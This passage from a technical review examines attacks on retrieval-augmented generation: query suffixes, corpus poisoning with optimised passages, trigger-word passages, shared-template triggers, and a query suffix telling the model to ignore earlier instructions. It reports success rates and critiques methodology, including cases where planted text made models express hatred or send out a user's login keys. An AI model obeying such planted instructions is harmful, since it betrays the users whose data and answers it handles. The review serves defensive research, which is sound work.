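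DeRAG beats random suffixes on all four collections, but it also ran for many more iterations. On the three harder collections, it averaged 993 to 3,403 iterations per query, while the random baseline averaged 32 to 44. A random search with the same number of iterations would show how much of DeRAG's advantage comes from its evolutionary method rather than from the extra iterations.

The attack also works outside dense retrieval. When Wang and Yu replaced cosine similarity with the BM25 score, the growing suffix got the target into the top ten for 81 to 99 percent of queries. On three of the four collections, its success rate was well above its rate against BERT.

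Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* that searches of this general kind can also work on encoders trained for retrieval, where random strings almost never do, though they were not trying to promote a chosen passage. DeRAG's percentages are therefore a poor guide to its success on a production retriever, and the DeRAG paper does not show how they would change with millions of documents.

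### Asking for the passage in plain language

Instruction-following retrievers accept a query and a description of what counts as relevant. For example, someone might ask for bread recipes and add that they must not use yeast. An ordinary dense retriever may treat "yeast" as part of the topic and return recipes that contain it. An instruction-following retriever learns from examples in which the right passage depends partly on the instruction.

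In *Promptriever*, Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to follow instructions, using nearly 500,000 examples based on MS MARCO, each with its own instruction. It improved on earlier results by 14.3 points in a test of following detailed relevance instructions, and it was less sensitive to how the query and instruction were phrased. These properties are useful in any search tool, but they also let a user who wants harmful material describe it precisely, without scores, repeated trials or meaningless tokens.

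BehnamGhader and colleagues added passages matching harmful requests to Wikipedia, then tested six retrievers, including Promptriever, on those requests. DPR and Contriever are older models, and the other four are built on large language models. The researchers also measured ordinary retrieval on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the last two columns give the share of those questions for which the first retrieved passage contained the answer. All figures are percentages.

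| Retriever | Matching harmful passage first | Matching passage in top five | Any harmful passage first | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16.0 | 34.4 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 53.1 |
| Contriever | 50.2 | 71.9 | 90.8 | 40.6 | 53.1 |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35 | 81.9 | 99.0 | 50.9 | 66.6 |
| NV-Embed | 59.0 | 78.5 | 97.5 | 59.6 | 72.3 |
| Promptriever | 49.2 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 50.2 | 66.8 |
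| BGE-en-icl | 52.7 | 78.5 | 93.9 | 62.7 | 74.7 |

Counting only the passage that matches each request probably understates what a malicious user could find. Many of the requests overlap, with at least 24 about explosive devices, so a passage written for one may also answer another. LLM2Vec ranked the matching passage first for 61.35 percent of requests, but ranked some harmful passage first for 99 percent.

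LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built on language models that had already undergone safety training, but this evidently did little to stop them from retrieving harmful passages. Safety training teaches a model to write refusals to certain requests, whereas a retriever only produces a vector, and the system returns the k nearest passages whatever the request. The later contrastive training rewards the model for placing requests near the passages that satisfy them and gives it no reason to treat harmful requests differently.

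### Retrieval skill and misuse

BehnamGhader and colleagues describe a strong correlation between ordinary retrieval performance and performance on harmful requests, but their results support a weaker claim. A strong correlation would mean that progress in retrieval brings more misuse.

For first-place results, the correlation across the six retrievers is about 0.48 with Natural Questions and 0.66 with TriviaQA. Much of this correlation comes from DPR, which does badly on harmful requests. Without DPR, the correlations fall to 0.35 and 0.38, and five models are too few to establish a relationship of that size. For top-five results, the correlations across all six retrievers are higher, at 0.68 and 0.83.

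The individual results are also less consistent than the paper's summary, which states that all four newer models beat DPR and Contriever on both kinds of task. Contriever ranked the matching harmful passage first slightly more often than Promptriever did. BGE-en-icl was the best of the six on ordinary questions but only third on harmful ones. Contriever and DPR performed equally well on TriviaQA, but Contriever ranked the matching harmful passage first three times as often.

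DPR's low score is probably not a sign of safety, since DPR may just be bad at retrieving this kind of text. It was trained on factual questions paired with Wikipedia passages, whereas the harmful requests are mostly commands and the passages that answer them read like instructions. Dense retrievers can do poorly on kinds of text they haven't seen in training. An operator who chose DPR for its low score would also get worse results on ordinary questions than with any of the four newer models.

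Retrievers that are better at finding passages for ordinary requests are plausibly also better at finding them for harmful ones, because the task is the same. A retriever could be good at one and bad at the other only if its training treated them differently, which standard retrieval training doesn't do.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested more specific requests. They had a language model write ten different passages for each of 50 harmful requests. A model then wrote a detailed query for each passage, based on the features that set it apart. A harmless equivalent would be asking for the one bread recipe out of ten that needs no oven. Promptriever gave the described passage an average rank of 2.09, counting from zero, so about two other passages typically ranked above it.

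That is better than chance, since the average would have been 4.5 if the ten related passages had always taken the first ten places in random order. But it doesn't show that following instructions made the difference, because the experiment tested only Promptriever, and a detailed query gives even an ordinary retriever more words to match. The queries were also based on the passages themselves, whereas a real user wouldn't know in advance which details the collection contains.

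### The effect of machine-written passages

A language model wrote all the harmful passages, because realistic ones are hard to collect. BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that retrievers may favour model-written text, which would make the harmful passages easier to find than human-written ones.

Later work shows that many retrievers do prefer machine-written text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contained human-written passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning. The five models trained mainly on labelled examples of relevant passages favoured the machine-written versions in almost every collection. General embedding models and models trained without such labels gave mixed results.

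The preference seems to come from the training data. Passages that people have marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific in vocabulary than the rest of the collection, and machine-written text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever can therefore learn to treat these qualities as signs of relevance. When Huang and colleagues trained Contriever on MS MARCO, its preference shifted towards machine-written text, which it then favoured on 12 of the 14 collections. BehnamGhader and colleagues used a version of Contriever with MS MARCO training, so the bias probably affects their results for that model. None of the 13 retrievers was built on a large language model, so the size of the effect is unknown for the other four.

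This bias would mainly inflate the share of requests for which any harmful passage ranked first, because the harmful passages compete with human-written Wikipedia text. It can't easily explain why a retriever ranks the matching passage above the other harmful ones, since a language model wrote them all.

The matching rates could be considerably lower for harmful material on the real web. The language model wrote each passage in direct response to the request, and most of the published examples open with a title that nearly repeats it. Real web material was not written to answer these requests and would seldom match their wording so closely. The ranking of the retrievers may stay the same on such material.

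### An irrelevant passage or a relevant one

DeRAG succeeds when the retriever mistakenly ranks an irrelevant passage highly. Better training might correct that error, and a reranker might detect the mismatch between query and passage. The plain request, by contrast, relies on the retriever working as designed. The passage is relevant, so a good reranker would move it further up, and the result would count as a success on a standard test of retrieval quality.

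BehnamGhader and colleagues gave three safety-trained language models up to ten passages retrieved by NV-Embed and used LlamaGuard, an automatic classifier, to judge whether the responses were harmful. All three models produced harmful responses more often with the passages than without them. With ten passages, LlamaGuard flagged 67.12 percent of Llama-3-8B's responses.

That result depends on one classifier and on the same machine-written passages, but a later benchmark supports it with text from Wikipedia. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles. They supplied the passages directly, so their results reflect how the generators behave, not how well a retriever works. The models gave the correct harmful answer to 6 to 26 percent of the questions without passages, and to 41 to 91 percent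 with a passage that contained the answer. With random passages on safe subjects, the share was at most 3.2 percent, and it was lower for every model than without passages.

Random passages are irrelevant, like DeRAG's targets, although a successful DeRAG attack may also leave useful passages in the prompt. The comparison suggests that an evolved suffix makes sense only for an attacker who wants someone else's answer to be wrong. An attacker who wants harmful information gains nothing from an irrelevant passage and can get further with an ordinary request.

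The benchmark also suggests that the link between skill and misuse may not extend to generators. Among the five models, those that were better at using retrieved passages for ordinary questions tended to answer fewer harmful questions correctly when their context contained the answer (r = −0.70). Five models are too few to settle this, but developers can at least train a generator to refuse harmful requests.

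Operators have difficulty keeping harmful passages away from the generator. In tests of language models that write their own search queries, *SafeSearch* (2025) found that filtering either the queries or the documents reduced harmful answers only marginally and usually made the system less helpful. Some answers were harmful even when every document the model received was safe.

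## Altered queries combined with planted passages

An attacker who can only alter a query is limited to the passages already in the collection. GGPP, the gradient-based prefix attack, can make the retriever return a true passage about the wrong person, but it can't give the generator a false statement. An attacker who can also add passages controls their content, and can write a passage and the addition to the query so that they match, which makes the passage much easier to retrieve.

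Suppose an attacker appends a question to the user's, and the added question makes up 60 percent of the combined text. Suppose also that the two questions are unrelated, with orthogonal vectors. If the encoder roughly averages its tokens, the combined query has a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the user's question and 0.83 to the attacker's. A correct passage with a similarity of 0.90 to the user's question then has a similarity of only 0.50 to the combined query. A planted passage that opens with the attacker's question, and has a similarity of 0.95 to it, scores 0.79 against the combined query. Five such passages can take every place in the top five results. The attacker needs no gradients or trial queries, and doesn't have to know what the user asked.

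The price is a second kind of access, so it matters how much an attacker can do with planted passages alone.

### Planted passages and unaltered queries

Corpus poisoning means adding passages to a collection so that the retriever will return them. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed that a few passages could be retrieved for a large share of questions. They grouped the training questions of Natural Questions by vector similarity and made one 50-token passage for each group. Each passage began as a random text from the collection, and they replaced its tokens one at a time to raise its average similarity to the group's questions. They chose the replacements using HotFlip, an older form of the gradient-guided replacement in GGPP.

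In the paper's best-known result, 50 passages optimised on Natural Questions were tested on eight other collections with one retriever, Contriever. In five of them, including finance (94.1 percent) and the forum Quora (97.2 percent), at least one planted passage entered the top 20 for over 94 percent of questions. The rate was lower for scientific papers (76.1 percent) and debating arguments (69.6 percent), even though those were the two smallest collections. The passages were mostly meaningless, and the test did not measure the effect on answers. When the researchers kept a conspiracy theorist's slogan at the start of each passage, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 84.2 to 11.7 percent with one passage and from 98.1 to 59.6 percent with ten.

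Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code and added two retrievers. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions test questions for which one of 50 planted passages entered the top 20.

| Retriever | Original result | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever with MS MARCO training | 80.9 | 96.0 |
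| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR trained on several datasets | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| Dragon+ | not tested | 19.6 |
| TAS-B | not tested | 18.0 |
| DPR trained on Natural Questions | 18.8 | 7.0 |

The reproduction by Li and colleagues supports the main findings, with one large discrepancy. For Contriever trained on MS MARCO, a single passage succeeded for 48.4 percent of questions in the reproduction but only 0.5 percent in the original. Li and colleagues suspect that the original figure is a typing error. Both versions of Contriever are far easier to attack than the other retrievers. Zhong and colleagues reached at least 50 percent success against every retriever they tested, but they needed up to 500 passages.

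Vector length seems to explain much of the difference. All these retrievers rank passages by the inner product, which equals ‖q‖ ‖p‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the query vector q and the passage vector p. A long passage vector can therefore score well even when its direction is a poor match for the query's. In one of the reproduction's tests, Contriever's vectors for planted passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. At those lengths, a planted passage with a cosine of 0.2 to the query scores as highly as an ordinary passage whose vector points in exactly the same direction as the query's. With Dragon+, the planted vectors were only 8 percent longer than ordinary ones.

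The original method took about four hours to make one passage. Li and colleagues reduced this to 15 minutes with a simple identity. The average inner product of a passage with many questions equals its inner product with their average vector,

(1/n) Σ qᵢ · p = q̄ · p,

so the search can aim at one vector instead of thousands. They also tried aiming at the average of passages from the collection, which requires no knowledge of users' questions. Planting 0.01 percent of the collection was then enough to enter the top 20 for over 80 percent of queries with either version of Contriever. In the smaller of the two collections tested, which has 8,674 passages, that is about one passage. The attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

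All these attacks require the weights of the encoder that the target retriever uses. Passages optimised on one retriever usually had a success rate of zero on another, and the rate was never above 8.9 percent. None of the original passages worked on BM25.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, argue that researchers' frequent use of Contriever has skewed findings about how vulnerable dense retrievers are. They attacked nine retrievers with a stronger gradient method, GASLITE, and found Contriever unusually vulnerable. Retrievers using the inner product were also more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity, which fits the vector-length explanation because cosine similarity ignores length. Susceptibility was also correlated with anisotropy, the extent to which a model's embeddings cluster in a narrow range of directions. A plausible reason is that when the embeddings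 of many questions point in roughly the same direction, one passage can lie close to all of them.

In the main scenario, the attacker targets questions about one subject, such as a public figure, and has seen only a sample of them. Each planted passage starts with the attacker's message and ends with optimised text. In one test, a single passage entered the top ten for more than 65 percent of unseen questions about the chosen subject. Planting passages equal to at most 0.0001 percent of the collection, or about nine passages in a collection the size of MS MARCO, was generally enough to appear among the top results for most such questions. Reaching questions on all subjects took many more passages.

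Cosine similarity offers little protection when the attacker knows the exact question. GASLITE consistently ranked its passage first in that case. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes an attack that did nearly as well without the model's weights. It puts a short optimised prefix before a malicious instruction and plants the result as a single document. That document entered the top five for nearly 100 percent of target questions across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models, including commercial ones. The retriever never returned the instruction without the prefix.

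Their search needs only the embeddings that a commercial provider returns for any text. For each position in the prefix, it keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and all tokens start out equally likely. It samples a batch of prefixes, scores each by the document's similarity to the question, and selects the best. It then moves the probabilities towards the tokens in that group:

new probability = (1 − α) · old probability + α · share among the best prefixes.

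A token's probability at a given position rises from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent if 20 percent of the best prefixes contain it there and α is 0.5. Chang and colleagues prove that this method comes close to finding the best possible prefix if each position contributes to the score independently. Real encoders don't meet that condition, because a token's effect depends on its neighbours, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. The method cost as little as $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's embedding models.

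In their most serious demonstration, a user asked a multi-agent system to summarise emails on a common topic, and one planted email led GPT-4o to send out the user's login keys in over 80 percent of trials. Each prefix targets only one question, which the researchers assume the attacker knows or can guess. That assumption is reasonable for routine office requests but less so for open-ended ones.

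### Passages tied to a word in the query

An attacker can target a word or name that users are likely to type, without guessing the whole question or altering the query. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) plant a single passage designed so that the retriever returns it only when a query contains a chosen trigger, such as "Netflix" or "LeBron James".

One might expect that repeating the trigger many times in the passage would be enough. The researchers tried this with three triggers on Contriever, and the passage never entered the top five. One word changes the vector of an ordinary question only slightly, and a passage that consists of little else doesn't resemble any question. They therefore used HotFlip to optimise the passage, with the loss

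L = (1/n) Σ [ s(p, qⱼ) − s(p, qⱼ + w) ],

where s is the similarity score, p the passage, qⱼ an ordinary query, and qⱼ + w the same query with the trigger w added. The loss falls as the passage moves closer to queries with the trigger and further from the same queries without it.

The attack can work only if the trigger shifts all queries in a similar direction. If retrieval is simplified to a single fixed score threshold, some vector must have an inner product above the threshold with every query containing the trigger and below it with every other query. The researchers examined 198 trigger words, using 50 queries with each word and 50 without it. A linear model separated the two groups nearly perfectly for almost all the words, but only about half of the triggers succeeded more than once in the attack itself. The distance between the two groups' average vectors better predicted which triggers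 would work.

The main experiments used MS MARCO, with 25 test questions for each trigger and three runs. With Contriever, the planted passage missed the top five for 0 to 10.7 percent of questions, depending on the trigger. It missed for 6.7 to 48 percent with the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, and for 29.3 to 62 percent with DPR, even when the passage was twice as long. The main results therefore come from the retriever that was easiest to attack of the three. A passage optimised for Contriever entered the top five for 16 percent of questions on the MS MARCO version and for none on DPR or ANCE.

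The passage also contained a command to the generator. When the command was to express hatred of the trigger, four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters did so for 80 to 96 percent of questions, and none did so without the attack. Two of them needed extra text, optimised with the generator's gradients, to do this reliably. When the command was to refuse to answer, the models refused 66.7 to 100 percent of questions, but they also refused up to 57.3 percent of the same questions without the attack. In the weakest case, Gemma-7B with the trigger "Spotify", the attack raised refusals from 57.3 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4 refused 10.7 to 25.3 percent of questions under attack, but Chaudhari and colleagues don't report how often it refused without one.

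They also succeeded against Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions from a user's own files, without knowing which retriever it used. This is surprising because their passages rarely transferred between known retrievers. The evidence is a handful of example questions, which is enough to show that transfer is possible but not to estimate how often it would occur.

### A trigger inside a shared prompt

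A trigger chosen by the attacker can be longer and rarer than a word that users happen to type. In AIP, Chaturvedi and colleagues put the trigger in a shared prompt template. They use a language model to find a phrase that sounds natural but is uncommon in the collection, then insert it into both the template and five planted documents. In their medical example, the template asks for affordable treatments and ends with an odd slogan about buying medicine cheaply. A planted document recommends a particular drug in almost the same words.

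A genetic algorithm then revises the template and documents together, replacing words with synonyms and keeping the versions that score best. The score combines three averages of cosine similarity:

f = λ₁ f₁ − λ₂ f₂ + λ₃ f₃.

Here f₁ is the similarity of the planted documents to questions on the target topic placed inside the template, f₂ is the similarity of genuine documents to those questions, and f₃ is the similarity of genuine documents to questions on other topics. The weights λ balance the three terms. The third term keeps the template useful for other questions, so people continue to share it.

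Chaturvedi and colleagues call the attack black-box because it uses no gradients. But computing the score still requires embeddings, so the attacker must be able to run the retriever's encoder or a close substitute. For the medical collection, the researchers tested a version of DPR that they had trained further on that data, and an outsider would not have that model.

The table shows the percentage of questions on the target topic for which the system gave the attacker's answer. The baselines are four earlier attacks that the researchers adapted to this setting.

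| Collection | Best of four baselines | Shared trigger, no joint revision | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSquad (medicine) | 28.57 | 71.42 | 95.23 |
| AmazonQA (products) | 71.42 | 41.20 | 91.66 |
| MoviesQA (films) | 76.19 | 71.40 | 93.64 |

The paper reports an advantage of about 58 points over the average of all the baselines. The lead over the best baseline is 67 points on the medical collection and 17 to 20 on the others. The middle column shows how much an attacker gains just from putting the same phrase in both the query and the planted passage. This alone succeeded for about 71 percent of questions on two of the three collections.

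The test probably used only about 21 questions at a time, since many of the percentages are multiples of 1/21. At that size, one more failure would lower a result by almost five points. The questions were also paraphrases of a base question, so they are a fair test of rewording but a weak test of different questions on the same topic.

On the medical collection, one version of the template succeeded for every test question when the generator was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and for 80.95 percent when it was Gemini. The attack still usually worked after small edits of the kind users might make. Changing one word of the template at random lowered success from 95.23 to 83.33 percent, and changing five lowered it to 76.29 percent.

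The template also appeared to improve answers on other topics, which would encourage people to use it. The share of correct answers was 5 to 16 percentage points higher, depending on the collection, than for questions that contained only a keyword such as "cost-effective". Any sensible template might produce the same gain, and the paper doesn't compare the malicious template with the harmless one it was made from.

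It is debatable how far the attack exploits a fault in the retriever. A user who asks for affordable treatments for a parasite should receive documents about affordable treatments for parasites, and the planted documents fit that description. The manipulation is that the attacker wrote both the documents and part of the question. As with plain requests for harmful material, a more accurate retriever might make the attack work better.

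### A suffix added in transit

In PIDP-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, the attacker appends text to every query. This text makes the user's request look finished, then gives an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, followed by a question the attacker chose. The attacker also plants five passages in the collection, each of which opens with that question and then supports a wrong answer to it.

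The paper's outline of the method includes a step that optimises the suffix, but the experiments used a fixed template. A language model wrote the planted passages, without a search to adjust them to the retriever. The attack relies entirely on the match between the two copies of the question, as in the example with vectors at right angles. This match was enough for planted passages to fill over 99 percent of the top-five places on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 83.6 percent on MS MARCO.

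Wang and colleagues tested eight language models, from 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen to Llama 4 Maverick, with Contriever as the only retriever. The attacker's answer appeared in 96 to 100 percent of responses on Natural Questions, 97 to 100 percent on HotpotQA and 89 to 99 percent on MS MARCO, averaging 98.1 percent. These figures leave out other models mentioned in the paper, including some that refused to cooperate with any of the attacks and some on which PIDP-Attack did worse than the main baseline.

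That baseline is PoisonedRAG, an earlier method that plants passages written for each user question and leaves the query alone. It averaged 92 percent. PIDP-Attack probably succeeds more often because it changes the question, so that the instruction and the passages both point to the same reply. PoisonedRAG has to make the model answer the user's original question wrongly, and the model may have learned the right answer in training. Better retrieval doesn't explain the difference, at least on MS MARCO, where PoisonedRAG filled more of the top five (88.4 percent) but succeeded less often with every model.

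For the same reason, users would often notice the attack. Someone who asks when a bridge opened and receives the name of a film director will see that something is wrong, though the response still counts as a successful attack. The attack can disrupt a service or insert an advertisement, but it will deceive people only when their question happens to be close to the attacker's.

The results also rest on only one target question and one wrong answer per dataset. On MS MARCO, the attack succeeded around 30 percent of the time with one planted passage and over 90 percent with five. On the other two datasets, two planted passages were enough for a success rate over 95 percent. A longer context weakened the attack in some cases. With Qwen2.5-7B on MS MARCO, success fell from 97 to 82 percent when the generator received ten passages instead of five, because at least half of the ten were genuine.

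Contriever's unusual weakness probably matters less here than in corpus poisoning. The planted passages are ordinary text that matches the query, so any retriever that recognises a repeated question should rank them highly, as should BM25. This would avoid the main obstacle to the gradient methods, whose passages rarely work on a second retriever. It still needs testing, since Wang and colleagues leave other retrievers to future work.

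The suffix alone is much less reliable. When testing it without planted passages, Wang and colleagues counted a response as steered if it contained the wrong answer or even one significant word from the attacker's question. By that lenient measure, the suffix succeeded on 0 to 98 percent of questions, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the attack needs both parts. But their suffix only asks a question and never gives the wrong answer, so without planted passages nothing directs the model to that answer. They don't compare the attack with a plain suffix that tells the model what to say. An attacker who can rewrite queries might do just as well with that, and wouldn't need access to the collection.

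RAG-Pull, by Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, more directly compares changing one side with changing both. Its attack on programming assistants inserts invisible characters into the query, into malicious code in the collection, or into both. Changing either one could draw the retriever towards the malicious code, and changing both succeeded almost every time. A programmer who pastes the altered query sees nothing unusual, whereas a suffix would be conspicuous. The answer need not look wrong either, because the retrieved code can introduce a vulnerability into a program that otherwise does what the programmer wanted.

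### Access, visibility and reported success

The success rates in this table come from the papers' own tests.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Knowledge of the models | What the user might notice | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 50 passages | Retriever's weights | Meaningless text among the sources | Top 20 for 18.8% (DPR) to 99.4% (Contriever) of Natural Questions |
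| GASLITE | One passage in the test cited | Retriever's weights | A message followed by odd text | Top 10 for over 65% of questions on one subject |
| Chang and colleagues | One passage per target question | Embeddings from a provider | An odd prefix in one source | Top 5 for nearly 100% of target questions |
| Phantom | One passage; users supply the trigger | Retriever's weights, and the generator's for some goals | A hostile answer or a refusal | Hostile answers to 80–96% of questions with small open models |
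| AIP | A shared template and five passages | Embeddings | A template that reads naturally | Attacker's answer for 91.7–95.2% of questions |
| PIDP-Attack | A suffix on every query and five passages | None | An answer to a different question | Attacker's answer in 89–100% of responses |

The first three rows measure retrieval and the last three measure answers, so comparing percentages across the two groups doesn't show which attack is stronger. The retrieval figures also use different cutoffs, and a passage that ranks in the top 20 may not reach a generator that receives only five passages. The attacks also differ in how many questions one set of passages has to cover. Chang and colleagues write a new passage for each question, while Zhong and colleagues try to cover thousands of questions with 50 passages.

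Even figures within one paper can be misleading. Wang and colleagues list an average of 45.8 percent for their suffix without planted passages and 98.1 percent for the full attack in the same column. The 45.8 percent uses the lenient measure and covers three models, while the 98.1 percent requires the exact wrong answer and covers eight. GGPP scores 82.9 percent in the same comparison, but they gave it planted passages written for each question, which the original GGPP attack doesn't use.

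PoisonedRAG is a baseline in two of the papers, and its success rate varies widely with the test setup. Wang and colleagues report rates of 77 to 100 percent with Contriever and passages written for the exact question. Chaturvedi and colleagues report 4.8 to 66.7 percent with DPR and paraphrased questions.

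## How ordinary changes in wording affect dense retrievers

People who want the same information seldom type the same query. For UQV100, a public collection of search queries, crowd workers read a short description of what someone wanted to know and wrote a query for it, producing an average of 57.7 different queries per description. A good retriever should return mostly the same passages for all of them, and researchers test this by rewording queries without changing their meaning.

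### Average and worst-case damage

Tests of this kind involve no attacker. The researcher makes random changes to many queries and averages the loss. If s(q) is the retrieval score for a query q, and v is a random change, the test estimates

average loss = E[ s(q) − s(v(q)) ].

An attacker chooses the change, and looks for

worst-case loss = max over v of [ s(q) − s(v(q)) ].

Suppose a query has 1,000 possible variations, and a retriever finds the right passage for all but one. The average loss is 0.1 percent and the worst-case loss is 100 percent. A handful of random draws will almost certainly miss the harmful variation, but an attacker needs to find only that one to make retrieval fail.

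*Adv-BERT* (2020) shows that a targeted typo can do much more damage than a random one to a BERT sentiment classifier. Accuracy was 92.9 percent on clean text, 86.1 percent with one typo in a random word, and 69.0 percent with one typo in the word with the largest gradient. With seven or more typos, however, random ones did more damage, so choosing words by gradient didn't find the true worst case. The damage from a published attack is therefore only a lower limit on what the best possible attack could do.

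A targeted query also differs from an ordinary variation because the attacker often wants to promote a particular document, not just displace others, and can use strings that no ordinary user would type.

### The kinds of variation

Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, compared pairs of queries from UQV100 and sorted the differences into six categories. Two categories, which accounted for 43 percent of the differences, change what the query asks for, by making it broader or narrower or by moving to another aspect of the subject. The other four keep the meaning: misspelling, word order, paraphrasing, and "naturality", a switch between a full question and keywords. Paraphrasing here includes synonym replacement, which later work often treats as a fifth type.

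Penha and colleagues wrote ten programs that produce such changes. The table shows the main methods applied to an invented query, "how do i remove rust from a bicycle chain".

| Change | How a program makes it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Swaps or replaces letters in one word | how do i remove rust from a bicylce chain |
| Synonym | Replaces one word, using word vectors or a thesaurus | how do i remove rust from a bike chain |
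| Paraphrase | Translates the query into German and back, or uses a model trained on equivalent questions | what is the best way to clean a rusty bike chain |
| Word order | Swaps two random words | how do i remove bicycle from a rust chain |
| Naturality | Deletes common function words | remove rust bicycle chain |

These programs often fail to keep the query's meaning. When the researchers checked the output by hand, only about 36 percent of the thesaurus replacements were valid. One turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". The researchers accepted every change in word order without checking, although swapping the cities in "flights from paris to rome" reverses the trip.

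Penha and colleagues removed invalid query variations and found that the rest lowered ranking quality by about 20 percent on average, with typos doing the most harm. All of their systems used keyword matching for the first search, so the results don't show how dense retrievers respond. They are relevant to rerankers, though, because quality still fell by 9 percent when the first search used the original query and only the reranker received the altered one.

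### What a typo does to the vector

An encoder works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Its tokeniser keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into smaller pieces. BERT's does this by repeatedly taking the longest piece that is in its vocabulary. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives two examples. BERT splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", whose embeddings together approximate the word's meaning. It splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into three pieces whose embeddings don't combine into anything like "nature".

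The effect on a query is easy to calculate for an encoder that simply averages the query's token vectors. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents rust removal and the second represents bicycles. For the keyword query "remove rust bicycle chain", "remove" and "rust" are both (1, 0), "bicycle" is (0, 1) and "chain" is (0.6, 0.8). The query has a cosine similarity of 1.00 to a passage about bicycle chains at (0.8, 0.6), and 0.82 to one about rusty garden tools at (1, 0).

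Changing "bicycle" to "bike", whose vector is (0.1, 0.95), barely matters, with similarities of 1.00 and 0.84. But if the misspelling "bicylce" breaks into three pieces, each with the vector (0.3, −0.3), the similarities become 0.78 and 1.00, and the garden tools rank first. Deleting the word would do less harm, giving 0.94 and 0.96, because the misspelling adds noise as well as removing the word's contribution.

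A paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a query and leave the query's vector close to where it was, because each new word has a vector near that of the word it replaces.

Real encoders use context, so the surrounding words may help them interpret a misspelled one. Some typos also leave the informative pieces of a word intact, as Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas point out in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022). Which word is misspelled also matters. In their tests on MS MARCO, a basic dense retriever had a Recall@50 of 39.0 percent with typos in random content words and 34.2 percent with typos in the words that best distinguished the query. Training on misspelled queries reduces the damage.

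### Eight retrievers and five kinds of change

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, published in April 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on recent models. It covers eight dense retrievers. Two are BERT-style encoders, Contriever (110 million parameters) and BGE-M3 (561 million). The other six are built on large language models and have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Of these, Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed had extra training for questions that require reasoning.

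The researchers used queries from Natural Questions, MS MARCO, HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and FiQA (financial questions). They searched the full collections, three of which hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. They made five kinds of change to the queries, counting synonyms and paraphrases separately, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

Their measure is nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives more credit to relevant passages ranked higher. If a query has a single relevant passage at rank r, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. Below tenth place, the score is 0. The table shows the percentage by which each change reduced the original score, and many of the figures are approximate.

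| Change | MS MARCO | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Contriever 42; DIVER and ReasonEmbed 27; BGE-M3 17; Qwen3, Linq and GTE 6–12 | Contriever 24 on Natural Questions |
| Synonym | 22–27 | Usually more than misspelling on FiQA |
| Paraphrase | 13–20 | About 3 on HotpotQA |
| Word order | Small differences between model families | Contriever 3 on Natural Questions, several larger models higher |
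| Function words removed | 3–10 | BGE-M3 20.5 on Natural Questions and 16 on HotpotQA |

The models differ most clearly in how they handle typos. One misspelled word lowers Contriever's score on MS MARCO from 40.7 to about 24, close to the 21.8 that BM25 scores on correctly spelled queries. The three general-purpose large models stay above 38.

Size alone can't explain their advantage. ReasonEmbed and the Qwen3 retriever in the test are both built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but typos hurt ReasonEmbed's performance at least twice as much, probably partly because of something in its later training. Size does seem to help within the Qwen3 family, where the typo loss on Natural Questions fell from 17.4 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 10.1 percent for the largest.

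The larger models have little or no advantage over the older ones on synonyms. Part of this loss may be an artefact of the synonym methods. The researchers used the same two methods as Penha and colleagues, who found that many of the replacements changed the meaning, but the researchers don't describe a similar manual check. In their own example, "when did the apple iphone se come out" becomes "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". If a replacement changes the question, it may be correct for a retriever to return different passages. The paraphrase figures could instead understate the loss, because paraphrasing programs sometimes return the query unchanged.

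MS MARCO queries average 6 words and HotpotQA questions 17.6, so changing one word alters a much larger share of an MS MARCO query. This may be why paraphrasing did so little damage on HotpotQA.

A lower nDCG can look worse than it is for a system that generates answers. If the only relevant passage drops from first place to second, the score falls by 37 percent, but a generator that reads ten passages still receives it.

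### Other measurements on recent embedding models

Fact-checking provides more realistic changes in wording, because people alter claims as they repeat them. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested retrievers that match tweets to existing fact-checks. They used GPT-4o to write altered claims, then used it again to reject any that no longer matched the fact-check. They also use the term "worst-case", but they mean the largest edit of each kind and did not search for the most harmful one.

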